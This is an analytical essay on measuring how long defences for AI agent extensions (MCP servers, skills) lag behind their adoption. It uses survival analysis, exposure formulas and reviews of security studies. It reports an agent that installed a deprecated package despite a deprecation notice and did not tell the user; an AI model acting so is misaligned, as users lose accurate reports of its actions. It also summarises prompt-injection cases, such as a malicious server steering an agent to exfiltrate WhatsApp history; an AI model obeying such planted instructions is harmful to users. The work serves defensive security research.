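An existing control does not protect users whose host lacks it or leaves it switched off. Koc and colleagues write that extension marketplaces "repeatedly outgrow their trust infrastructure", citing Alexa's voice skills, ChatGPT plugins and browser extensions, but their examples concern weak vetting and are undated. In these cases, protection may have arrived late, arrived on time and gone unused, or never arrived. To tell these apart, a researcher first has to decide which events to date.

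### Five events

A control can tie approval to a hash of an extension's files, so that an update needs a new approval. Five events in the history of such a control matter for measuring the delay.

| Event | What dates it | How the date can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone describes the threat | The first public account of the attack | Attackers may have used it earlier |
| Someone releases a defence | The first version that others can install | It may not work with the user's host |
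| A host includes it | The first stable release of the host that contains it | It may be off by default |
| Users run it | The date when it is active on a stated share of installations | Downloads of the host don't reveal its settings |
| Someone shows that it works | The first independent test against the stated threat | The result covers only the attacks and versions in the test |

The order can vary. Researchers may test a defence years before any host includes it, or hosts may ship one that nobody has tested.

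*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the dates need to stay separate. The study followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, a package system for Java, from the original fix to the projects that depended on the flawed code. For about 82% of the vulnerabilities with complete dates, a fixed release was out before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue. But 85.3% of the 1,677 downstream updates that the researchers could date came after the flaw was public, by a median of 88 days.

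Releasing a defence also doesn't prove that it works. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 repaired flaws in MCP servers and found that attackers could still exploit four.

Defence lag concerns a type of control across a whole population of users, but it is easy to confuse with patch delay and detection time. Patch delay is the time from the report of a single flaw to its fix, which was 13 days for Cursor's approval flaw. Detection time is the time from the appearance of a malicious extension until someone notices it, which was about eight days for the harmful version of postmark-mcp.

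An ecosystem can have short patch delays and a long defence lag. Cursor fixed its flaw quickly, yet all seven frameworks that Kan and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar flaw. Studies also define patch delay differently. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives a median of 34 days for developers to write a fix, and describes an earlier study that measured the delay until the patch reached users' machines.

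### Lag as the gap between two thresholds

Let A(t) be a measure of adoption at time t and B(t) a measure of defence. Choose a threshold for each, a and b. T_A is the first date on which A(t) ≥ a, and T_B is the first date on which B(t) ≥ b. The defence lag is

L = T_B − T_A.

The lag L is positive if adoption reached its threshold before the defence did, and negative if the defence reached its threshold first. If the defence hasn't reached its threshold by date C, when the data end, L is unknown but greater than C − T_A.

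Defence can be measured by availability, such as the share of hosts that include a sandbox, or by coverage, the share of installations in use on which the sandbox is running. A host update may bring availability to 50% in a day while coverage stays near zero, so any claim about the delay has to specify which measure it uses.

Adoption is also hard to measure. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public MCP tools and found download figures for servers that held 42,498 of them. Those figures don't show whether an agent ever called a tool. They leave out remote servers, which users don't download, and can count one machine several times. Software development tools account for 90% of the downloads, so a threshold based on downloads reflects adoption by programmers more than by people in other occupations. Repository counts, such as the 33,319 in *A Two-Dimensional Study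 of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), show how much developers publish but not how much of it people run.

Download counts can still show when growth was rapid, if the researcher tracks the same set of packages throughout. They are a poor substitute for the number of installations in use, which the next measure requires.

### Unprotected exposure

A lag of one year matters more if a million people use extensions in the meantime than if a hundred do. Unprotected exposure takes the numbers into account:

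E = Σ N_t × (1 − c_t × e_t).

The sum runs over periods of equal length. N_t is the number of installations in use during period t, c_t is the coverage of the control, and e_t is the control's effectiveness, the share of attacks in a stated threat model that it stops.

Suppose installations double every quarter, and a sandbox becomes available in the third quarter and stops 80% of the attacks in its threat model.

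| Quarter | Installations | Coverage | Coverage × effectiveness | Unprotected installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 0% | 0% | 200,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 10% | 8% | 368,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 25% | 20% | 640,000 |

Coverage rises quickly in the last two quarters, but the number of unprotected installations still grows, to 640,000. Total exposure over the year is 1,308,000 installation-quarters. Without the sandbox it would be 1,500,000, so the sandbox cuts exposure by 12.8%.

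Keeping unprotected installations at 368,000 in the fourth quarter would have required 67.5% coverage, because 800,000 × (1 − 0.675 × 0.8) = 368,000. Whenever installations double, the unprotected share must halve to keep the number of unprotected installations steady. Even full coverage with this sandbox would have left 160,000 installations unprotected in the fourth quarter, more than in the first.

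The fourth-quarter figure of 640,000 is the 600,000 installations without the sandbox plus 40,000, which is a fifth of the 200,000 installations that have it, because one attack in five would get past the sandbox. The total is therefore not a count of particular machines. It is not a count of victims either, because many installations may never be attacked.

The formula also assumes that people with the sandbox face the same attacks as everyone else. If the first people to switch it on are cautious users who install few risky extensions anyway, the formula overestimates how much harm the sandbox prevents.

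The same data can produce very different lags.

| Adoption threshold | Coverage threshold | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 installations | 25% | 3 quarters |
| 100,000 installations | 10% | 2 quarters |
| 400,000 installations | 10% | None |
| 800,000 installations | 10% | −1 quarter |
| 100,000 installations | 50% | More than 3 quarters |

Anyone who chooses the thresholds after seeing the data can report that the defence was late, on time or early. A fair study sets them beforehand and reports how the result changes under other reasonable thresholds.

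### Hard cases

A useful rule is to date the defence from the first release that an ordinary user can apply to extensions without designing the policy. AgentBound's containers come closer to meeting this rule than containers in general, which would have left the bookkeeper to work out which folders and addresses the invoice reader needed. Containers were also in common use long before MCP existed, so counting them as the defence would make the lag negative by years, as it would for almost any later technology. Their earlier date is still worth recording because it shows that the delay came from integrating a known technique, not inventing one.

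Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, so it counts towards availability from its release but towards coverage only where somebody has switched it on. Hasan and colleagues found a similar gap with Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the libraries a project uses. Of the repositories they studied, 78.2% had used Dependabot at some point, but only 8.5% of cases had its routine version updates configured at the time of the security updates they dated. Those cases took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a fixed release, compared with 110.6 days for cases without Dependabot. Part of that difference may reflect more attentive maintainers, but a survey of past use alone would have missed how few cases had routine version updates configured.

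The lag formula does not account for a decline in coverage after a defence reaches its threshold. Suppose a scanner covers 30% of installations in June, its maintainer then stops updating it, and half of its users drop it by December. With a threshold of 30%, L is measured up to June, and the later decline does not change it. The exposure formula does include the decline, because both coverage and effectiveness fall. A study can deal with this by requiring the defence to stay above its threshold for two quarters in a row. It should also count a scan only if it covered the version now running.

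A defence can also be available but unable to act in most cases. Since November 2025, users of pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, have been able to refuse any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that this policy can flag an attack only if an earlier release carried stronger evidence. That was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware. Even if everyone switched the policy on, c × e could not exceed 0.175 for attacks like those.

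### Where the clock starts

In May 2019, GitHub introduced support for SECURITY.md, a file that tells people how to report a security flaw privately. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (Termphaiboon, Kula and colleagues, 2025) measured how long 211 Python projects took to add the file, counting from each project's first commit, the first recorded change to its code.

The median delay was 3,523.2 days, or about 9.6 years, for the 184 projects that began before GitHub's announcement, and 581.1 days for the 27 that began afterwards. Most of the longer delay passed before GitHub supported the file. Half of the older projects dated from before mid-2012, so the reported medians suggest that the older group took very roughly three years from the announcement. The researchers repeated the comparison from 23 May 2019 and found that the older projects were still slower, but by much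 less than in the first comparison.

The shorter figure is also biased, because the study measured delays only in projects that had added the file. A project that began in 2022 could have waited at most about three years by the time of the 2025 study, so a new project that will take five years to add the file isn't among the 27. Neither median includes the 249 projects in the study without a policy.

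Measuring an agent host's delay from when it first loads third-party extensions is fairer than measuring from when the host first appears. A code editor may have existed for years before it could load an extension, and the second method would count those years as time without extension security. But researchers who count only hosts that now have a sandbox will still make new hosts look quick to add one, because they leave out new hosts that have yet to do so.

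In Maven, even the trend can depend on where the measurement starts. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) reports that the mean time from a flaw's introduction to its removal rises from 215 days in the original package to 2,075 days in packages ten dependency steps away, as delays add up along the chain. The time from each package's own faulty version to its next clean release, which reflects how quickly its maintainer acts, is roughly the same at every step.

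*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) counts time from the release in which a flaw first appears, including the time before anyone disclosed it. This measures exposure well, because a flaw can cause harm before defenders know about it, but it would be an unfair measure of how slowly they responded. A study of extension security should therefore measure exposure from adoption and separately report the time since the threat was first publicly described.

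### Defences that have not arrived

Some hosts will still lack a control when a study ends. Their delays are right-censored, meaning the researcher knows only the minimum delay for each. Leaving these hosts out makes the average delay look too short, because the slowest hosts are the most likely to be missing.

Shi and colleagues' repair study, for example, measured how long 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers stayed open after the earliest public report of each. The fixed flaws took 37.3 days on average to repair. The unfixed ones had been open for 92.3 days on average when data collection ended, so that figure is not a repair time.

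The paper's counts of maintainers' responses imply 41 fixed flaws and 12 unfixed ones. Even if maintainers had fixed all 12 on the last day, the average over the 53 would have been

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53 ≈ 49.8 days.

The true average is therefore at least a third longer than 37.3 days. If maintainers fix flaws at a constant rate, a better estimate is the total waiting time divided by the number of fixes, which is 2,637 / 41, or about 64 days. That assumption is strong, because maintainers probably fix the easy flaws first. If they do, the true average is even longer.

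Survival analysis handles such data without assuming a constant rate. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often a death, but here the event is a host adding a control. The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share of hosts still without the control after time t. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), which applies it to fixes in the Linux kernel, writes it as

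Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − d_k / n_k), over all event times t_k ≤ t.

Just before each time t_k, the researcher is still observing n_k hosts that lack the control, and d_k of them add it at t_k.

In an invented example of five hosts, three add a sandbox after 3, 5 and 8 months. The other two still lack one when their observation ends, at 6 and 12 months.

| Month | Hosts still observed without a sandbox | Hosts that add one | Estimated share still without |
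|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 30% |

The host with only 6 months of data leaves the count between months 5 and 8, without being treated as either protected or permanently unprotected. The estimated median is 8 months, when the share of hosts still unprotected first falls to half or below. The average of the three completed delays is only 5.3 months. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) recommends the median for this kind of data because a few extreme or heavily censored cases affect it less than they do the mean.

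If time is measured for every host from the date adoption reached its threshold, this median is the defence lag for a threshold of 50% of hosts. The method assumes that hosts whose observation ends early would have behaved like the others. Abandoned hosts probably break this assumption, because their developers are unlikely to add a sandbox later. A careful study would keep these hosts in the count for as long as people use them.

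### Event studies and fixed windows

Survival analysis measures when defences arrive but doesn't measure how well they work. The exposure formula also includes a control's effectiveness in ordinary use, which laboratory tests may not predict. An event study can estimate that effectiveness by comparing monthly outcomes before and after a dated change with outcomes in a group that didn't receive the change.

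Project Glasswing supplies a recent example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from its models. The main equation is

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β G_it + ε_it,

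where N_it is the number of vulnerabilities that firm i disclosed in month t. The term α_i absorbs each firm's usual level, δ_t absorbs whatever affected all firms that month, and ε_it is the remaining variation. G_it equals 1 once a firm has access, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%.

Mosk found no clear difference in trend between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect when the test assumed a launch one year earlier. Some firms had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Mosk used February 2026 as the baseline instead of March, when some firms already had access. The same problem would arise if a host tested a sandbox with selected users before its official release.

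The study also shows how to compare old and new cases fairly. Mosk counted a flaw as exploited only if evidence of an attack appeared within a fixed window of 30, 60 or 90 days after publication, and included only flaws that had been public for the full window. Without a fixed window, a flaw from January 2024 would have had almost three years to attract an attack and one from October 2026 less than a month, so recent flaws would have looked safer for that reason alone. Researchers could likewise check whether each host had a sandbox 12 months after it first loaded extensions, and leave out hosts that first loaded them less than a year ago.

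A fixed window isn't enough if one group's attacks come to light more slowly. Among exploited flaws published before April 2026, 76% of those in Glasswing firms' products had evidence of an attack within 90 days, compared with 38% for the Chinese firms. Mosk therefore added a second comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, for which the figure was 77%. Extension registries probably differ in the same way, because researchers watch some much more closely than others.

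A share can also fall without the count falling. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds of its earlier level. But the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably relative to the 26 other firms. The Glasswing firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. A registry could likewise halve its share of malicious skills by listing twice as many harmless ones, and its users would still face as many malicious skills as before.

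Mosk notes that a vendor's fix doesn't show whether or when users installed it. The study is evidence about how firms find and repair flaws, but it can't be used to calculate the coverage figure in the exposure formula.

### Comparing registries that act at different times

Registries introduce checks on different dates, and a staggered comparison takes advantage of this. Suppose registry X starts scanning in July, and its malicious listings fall from 6 to 3 per 1,000. Over the same period, registry Y has no scanner and its rate falls from 5 to 4. The estimated effect of the scanner is

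(3 − 6) − (4 − 5) = −2 malicious listings per 1,000.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have made all three look like the scanner's effect. Once Y starts scanning in October, a third registry that hasn't started can replace it in the comparison.

*Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) allows the comparison group to be units that never adopt the measure, units that haven't adopted it yet, or both. Its method assumes that nothing changes in anticipation of the measure. If registry X announces the scanner in May and attackers leave in June, before scanning starts, the "before" figure is too low. The simple calculation also assumes that X and Y would have changed by the same amount if neither had scanned. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) adds that a group with the measure from the first period has no "before",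 so the measure's effect on that group can't be estimated. This rules out any registry that has scanned since it opened.

Registries differ in size, age and popularity. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) accounted for similar differences among npm projects by matching, which means comparing projects with similar characteristics. Matching can account only for characteristics the researcher has measured, and a registry's appeal to attackers is hard to measure.

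The most serious problem is probably displacement. After the Glasswing launch, an outside researcher who had worked only on the firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Attackers may respond to a scanner the same way. If they move from X to Y, the rate at Y rises, and the comparison counts that added harm as a benefit of the scanner at X. Checking total malicious installs across all registries would help reveal this.

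### Reverse causation, shared shocks and few independent events

Causation between attacks and defences runs both ways. Bhardwaj counted a dozen new security tools that appeared on GitHub within thirty days of the ClawHavoc disclosure, in reaction to it. A plot of tools against attacks that month would have shown both rising together, which could be misread as evidence that the tools were useless or even harmful.

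A defence can look more effective than it is if a registry adopts it in response to attacks. A registry is most likely to add a scanner just after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Comparing registries that acted for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a release date set long before, reduces this bias. Adoption also attracts attackers, so part of a lag measured from adoption may be time in which there was little to defend against. It therefore helps to date the threat separately.

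A shared shock affects many hosts or registries at once. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) studied how long GitHub took to review security advisories whose fixes showed signs of work by AI agents. These reviews took 21.95 days on average, compared with 35.23 days for advisories from July 2022 to August 2025. Other advisories published in the same months as the AI-associated ones took 19.45 days, so reviews had become quicker for everyone and the AI-associated fixes had no clear advantage.

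Advisories can reach GitHub directly from the project or, more slowly, through the National Vulnerability Database. Segal and colleagues attributed 7.84 days of the 13.28-day improvement on the earlier period to greater use of the direct route, and the other 5.44 days to quicker reviews within each route.

Changes in which hosts are sampled can also distort adoption figures. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found MCP support in six of eight in April and eight of eleven in July. The drop from 75% to 73% is not evidence that any host removed MCP, because the July sample added agents, including Pi, which rejects MCP. Following the same hosts over time avoids this problem.

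Large datasets can also contain very few independent events. Mosk's main analysis has 3,360 monthly observations, but only 13 firms with access and essentially one launch. Mosk therefore also estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested the average of the 13 estimates, because running the study for longer doesn't add more of them. Two campaigns account for about half of the attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census that had earlier evidence of origin. For many purposes, all the malicious skills in a campaign like ClawHavoc count as one event, and a researcher who counts them separately will greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

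### A plan that could find no lag

Registering a study means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever thresholds give the most striking result. The following plan tests whether hosts were late to isolate local extensions. Its numbers are judgements, which another researcher could change only before collecting the data.

1. **Hosts.** List every open-source host above a stated level of use that loads third-party code on the user's machine, including hosts that have since closed. Treat hosts that share most of their code as one.
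2. **Adoption.** Follow a fixed set of MCP packages, and date adoption from the first of three consecutive months with more than one million downloads. Start each host's clock on that date or at its first stable release that loads extensions, whichever is later.
3. **Defence.** Find the first stable release that, with default settings, stops a test extension from reading a planted password file and from contacting an unlisted address. Two people date this release independently. Record optional isolation separately.
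4. **Lag.** Estimate the median delay with the Kaplan–Meier method. Hosts that pass when their clock starts have a delay of zero, and those that still fail at the end are censored.
5. **Comparison.** On the same hosts, measure the delay for one ordinary feature that takes similar effort to build.
6. **Exposure.** Where coverage is unknown, calculate the highest and lowest exposure that the evidence allows.

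The prediction is a median lag of more than six months. Each of these results would count against a particular claim:

- If at least half of the hosts pass the test when their clocks start, isolation was not late by this measure.
- If the 95% confidence interval for the median lies entirely below three months, any lag was short.
- If halving or doubling the download threshold brings the median below three months, the finding depends too much on the definition of adoption.
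- If the ordinary feature took just as long, hosts were slow to add features in general, and the delay is not specific to security.
- If even the highest estimate of unprotected installations falls for two consecutive quarters while total installations rise, protection is catching up.

The plan should also state when the result can neither confirm nor rule out a lag, for example if there are fewer than ten independent hosts or the interval runs from one month to two years.

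## What the record shows about the timing of defences

Anthropic released MCP and skills on known days, but the defences are much harder to date. Often the only evidence is the first time somebody tested or described one. The table therefore lists several entries as "by" a month, meaning that month or earlier.

| Event | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 25 November 2024 | 16 October 2025, then as an open standard on 18 December |
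| Rapid growth | February to April 2025, and again from January 2026 | By January 2026 |
| First public description of an attack | By April 2025 | By January 2026 |
| First scanner | By October 2025 | By January 2026 |
| First runtime control | Recommended in November 2024, first working version undated | Undated |
| First confirmed abuse | 17 September 2025 | About 27 January 2026 |
| Official guidance | By May 2026, on agents in general | By May 2026, on agents in general |

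### Attacks, warnings and official guidance

The earliest MCP attack in the table dates from April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a malicious server that offered a random fact of the day. The server's description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a legitimate WhatsApp server. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025), the source for this entry, was published by AuthZed, which sells access-control software.

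Despite the timeline's title, most of its nine entries are demonstrations by researchers or flaws in legitimate software. One is a bug at Asana that could have shown one customer's projects to another. Only postmark-mcp, an email server that began copying messages to an outsider in September 2025, was published to harm its users. Six of the other entries came earlier, and defenders had about five months of public warnings between the first demonstration and postmark-mcp.

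Skills had a shorter warning period than MCP. Bhardwaj dates the survey of 42,447 skills to January 2026 and names its scanner as SkillScan. The first ClawHavoc skills appeared on about 27 January. Confirmed abuse therefore came 103 days after skills launched, compared with 296 days for MCP. This compares only two cases, and the intervals aren't fully comparable because ClawHavoc attacked OpenClaw's marketplace, not one that Anthropic ran.

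It is hardest to establish when runtime controls first appeared. The first MCP specification recommended that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but that doesn't show when a host first offered the choice. By July 2025, Cursor was asking users to approve servers, although the approval covered only the server's name.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) cites official guidance on adopting agentic AI services carefully, issued jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners. That guidance appeared in May 2026, about eight months after the harmful version of postmark-mcp. OWASP, a non-profit security project, had published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025, and the US standards institute NIST had launched an initiative on agent security in February 2026. Guidance written specifically for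 MCP or skills could have appeared earlier or later.

Automatically collected dates also need checking. The earliest publication in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* is a paper on MCP's security boundaries dated 30 March 2024, eight months before Anthropic released the protocol. Either the date is wrong or the paper concerns something else. A chronology built from the database without checking such entries would wrongly place MCP security research before the protocol's release.

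### Security's share of publications and repositories

That study is the broadest source on when work on MCP's security began. It collected 802 publications from the academic database Lens.org and 33,319 repositories from GitHub in June 2026. To exclude toy projects, it kept only repositories with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits, which removed about three-quarters of the active repositories that contained code.

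Publications began to increase in April 2025 and peaked at 136 in March 2026. New repositories rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 2,144 in April, then stayed between 1,190 and 1,800 a month for the rest of the year. A second wave reached 4,026 in March 2026. The paper attributes 13.6% of all repositories to the first wave and 49.5% to the second, although the first wave's share is 15.5% when calculated from the paper's monthly counts.

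A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then sorted the work by the role MCP played in it. It could classify 773 publications with English abstracts and 28,325 repositories with enough English documentation.

| Role of MCP | Publications | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| A means of building or doing something else | 57.8% | 93.7% |
| The subject of security or privacy work | 12.9% | 1.4% |
| A protocol to propose or extend | 7.9% | 1.5% |
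| A subject to study or describe | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| A subject for benchmarks | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| A passing mention | 7.5% | 1.6% |

These percentages correspond to about 100 security publications and about 400 security repositories, so there are more repositories even though their share is much smaller.

The researchers also split the data at 1 January 2026. Security's share of publications barely moved, from 13.1% to 12.8%, while its share of repositories rose from 0.8% to 2.0% (from roughly 110 to 285). There are several reasons to doubt the face-value reading, that researchers in the field were interested in security from the start and developers followed about a year later.

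**Creation dates don't show use.** A repository's creation date records when somebody opened it. The code may not have worked until months later, and perhaps nobody ever ran it. The date can also be earlier than the defence itself, since a project that began in March 2025 and added a sandbox a year later still counts under March 2025. 384 of the repositories were created before MCP existed, so their creation dates can't show when they adopted it.

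The filter may also distort the trend. Recent repositories have had less time to collect stars or commits, so the filter may exclude more of them. But if security tools attracted stars faster than ordinary servers after ClawHavoc, it would have let in more of the new security tools and exaggerated the rise.

**The classifier's overall accuracy is weak evidence that it can identify security repositories.** The model's labels matched the researchers' for 93.7% of 380 sampled repositories. But 93.7% of all repositories are in the largest category, so giving every repository that label would probably have scored about the same. At a rate of 1.4%, the sample would have included only about five security repositories, and the paper doesn't report how many of them the model labelled correctly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.55.

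An error rate of 6.3% would mean about 1,780 wrong labels across the collection, more than four times the number of repositories labelled as security. If the model finds a share d of the real security repositories and wrongly adds a share f of the others, the true share p behind an observed share s is

p = (s − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the model finds 80% of the qualifying repositories. The observed 1.4% then corresponds to a true share of 1.75% if the model includes no others by mistake, but about 0.5% if it wrongly includes 1% of the others. The published accuracy is compatible with both.

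The rise in the observed share is more reliable than the share itself, because if the error rates stayed the same, the observed share could rise only if the true share did. The error rates may have changed, for instance if newer documentation mentions security more often regardless of what the project does. Mislabelling of repositories about compliance with the EU AI Act can be ruled out as the cause of the rise. That topic grew from 3 repositories to 307 between the two periods, enough to produce the whole rise if the model had mislabelled them. But 93.8% of the security repositories belong to the general MCP tooling topic, which leaves at most about 25 for all other topics combined.

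The security category includes attacks and threat models as well as defences, so it isn't a count of defences. It also probably misses the controls that matter most to ordinary users. For example, if a popular coding agent added a sandbox for MCP servers, its repository would still count as using MCP to build something else.

The 1.4% figure isn't obviously too low either, because the number of tools doesn't determine how many people they protect. One well-maintained sandbox could protect the users of ten thousand servers, even if 400 abandoned scanners protected nobody. The study supports the claim that developers paid more attention to MCP's security in 2026 than in 2025, but it doesn't show when any defence arrived.

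### Growth in tools that can change things

While these defences were appearing, the extensions people installed were becoming more powerful. Stein separates tools that read or analyse information from action tools, which change something outside the model, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

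These figures are shares of downloads. Only 36% of the tools developers had published by February 2026 were action tools, so a few popular servers account for much of the rise. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server.

The starting figure is weak because MCP was less than a week old at the end of November 2024. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, and applied that list to every earlier month. A server that at first only read files and later gained a tool to delete them would count as an action server from the start. This would make the early share too high, so the true rise could be steeper. But Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which gives extra weight to servers with many tools. A language model did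 the sorting, and human reviewers agreed with it 81% of the time.

The change matters for measuring exposure, because a count of unprotected installations gives a weather server the same weight as a payment server. Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same period, monthly downloads of MCP servers grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. An unprotected bookkeeper was more likely in early 2026 than a year earlier to have an agent that could act on an invoice it had misread.

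*A Two-Dimensional Study* found no security-focused repositories in its finance topic. This suggests that few developers had worked on rules specific to payments, such as checking a new account number against a firm's records. General security tools can still protect payment servers.

### A dozen tools in thirty days

Bhardwaj counts a dozen reactive security tools that appeared on GitHub within thirty days of the ClawHavoc disclosure, which is the most direct claim about how quickly defenders respond. If the count is right, it suggests that new scanners are released soon after a major attack.

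The evidence that these dozen tools were a reaction to the disclosure is thin. Bhardwaj describes some prominent ones but does not explain how the tools were found or how they were judged to be reactive. The paper also does not count the tools released in the thirty days before the disclosure, which would have shown whether the pace of releases changed. Bhardwaj presents a rival tool, SkillFortify, and argues that the dozen lack the formal guarantees it offers, so a large number of similar tools helps the case for SkillFortify.

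Bhardwaj highlights three of the dozen, and two of them are doubtful as reactions to ClawHavoc:

- **Snyk's agent-scan** came with the purchase of Invariant Labs, which had been demonstrating attacks on MCP since April 2025. Parts of it may be older than the campaign.
- **ToolShield** takes its rules from MalTool, a separate collection of malicious tools that researchers published on 12 February 2026. It reduced the success of attacks by 30%.
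- **Cisco's skill-scanner** looks for known malicious patterns. Its documentation warns that finding nothing does not mean there is no risk.

The repositories' creation dates and first releases would settle part of the question, but even verified dates would show only when the tools were released, not how widely they were used. In February 2026, OpenClaw had about 228,000 stars on GitHub, while agent-scan had about 1,500 and skill-scanner had 994. A star is a bookmark, and many users never leave one, so the ratio doesn't measure coverage, but it does show that far fewer people had noticed the scanners than the agent they were meant to protect.

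The count is therefore reasonable evidence that several developers released or promoted scanners soon after the attack. It doesn't show that users ran them, or that runtime controls became available as quickly.

### Signals that assistants don't check

Shan tested what happens when a defence is already available. Publishers can sign a release, attest how they built it, list its components or declare their official channels. These measures help only if somebody checks them before installing the software, and coding agents now do much of the installing.

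Shan registered the plan before the first trial. The test used six real research-software projects, with nine modified copies of each. One copy had no added signal, others had either one valid signal or all four, and two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer. The last copy reproduced contradictions from the project's own metadata. In each trial, an assistant had to install one copy in an isolated container. Shan took the results from the container's logs, not from the assistant's account.

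| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Checked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| **All registered trials** | **1,920** | **9 (0.5%)** | **0** |

In 8 of the 1,344 trials with a signal, assistants opened one. They opened none in the 384 trials without a signal. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.50). The ninth case involved the project with contradictory metadata. Forged signatures made no visible difference, because no assistant ran the command that would have exposed them.

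Requiring approval didn't help either. Assistants opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials when they had to request approval for each command, and in 6 of 960 when they did not. But a script granted every request, so the trials don't show what a careful person would have done. In a smaller supplement with three more capable models, an assistant opened a signal in 1 of 194 trials, and none checked it. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model at about a dollar per trial, didn't open a signal in any of its 50 trials.

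The pooled rate of 0.5% depends partly on the choice of models. The small local model supplied 1,200 of the 1,920 trials and usually finished in two turns, so it hardly read the files. Without it, the rate is 9 in 720, or 1.25%. No model did any checking, so the conclusion about checking doesn't depend on which models are included.

The setting limits how far the result applies to agent extensions. Shan tested research software, not MCP servers or skills, and used one fixed prompt. The containers had no network access, so an assistant could not consult a public record of signatures, and most installation commands failed because dependencies were missing. A host that verifies signatures automatically would also give a very different result. Shan recommends building such hosts because neither the models nor the approval step provided that verification.

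Within those limits, the trials show unusually clearly that a defence can be released without being used. All four signals were available in some conditions, but they protected no installations. The signals were also more available in the trials than they normally are. In an earlier check of 30 research projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with a build attestation and none with a list of components.

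### Warnings that come after the model's training

A warning can also fail because the agent learned about the software before the warning existed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes findings from the security company Glow on a group of MCP servers that Anthropic published as examples. Their maintainers archived them in May 2025 and will not fix them. The deprecated packages Glow counted have still had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025.

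Glow examined sessions in which a coding agent installed or suggested one of these servers. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the package's name from its training data, and in the rest the user asked for it by name. In one case, the agent chose an old server for GitHub even though GitHub maintains its own. Another agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

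Glow left out sessions in which agents chose something else, so the 98% doesn't mean that agents choose deprecated servers 98% of the time. The 17.3 million is a count of downloads, not people. Glow also sells security products. Still, one of the packages, server-github, had 185,239 downloads in a single week, which is hard to explain by a few forgotten machines.

Glow found four serious flaws in the servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. This flaw could let a hidden instruction on a web page start any program on the user's machine, under a permission the user gave for browsing. Help Net Security reports no known exploitation so far.

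A model may keep suggesting a deprecated package until its maker trains a new one. Ordinary software doesn't have this delay, because a developer who reads the deprecation notice can switch to another package the same day. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, thinks the models are unlikely to be updated because of the cost. The owners also can't remove the popular packages, because npm only allows removal if a package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and server-github had more than 600 times that.

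The quickest remedy is a runtime control. Many hosts can run a check chosen by the user before each command, and that check could block any deprecated server. Cohen points out that security companies can use this feature without waiting for the maintainers or the model makers. However, the check protects only users who install it, while a host that blocked deprecated servers by default would protect all its users.

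The repository study excluded archived repositories, so it could be missing archived servers with millions of downloads, even though it includes thousands of projects that nobody runs.

### Whether agent extensions repeat an older history

Some writers explain the timing of defences by arguing that agent extensions are repeating the history of browser extensions, Android apps and Alexa skills, only faster. The argument has four premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

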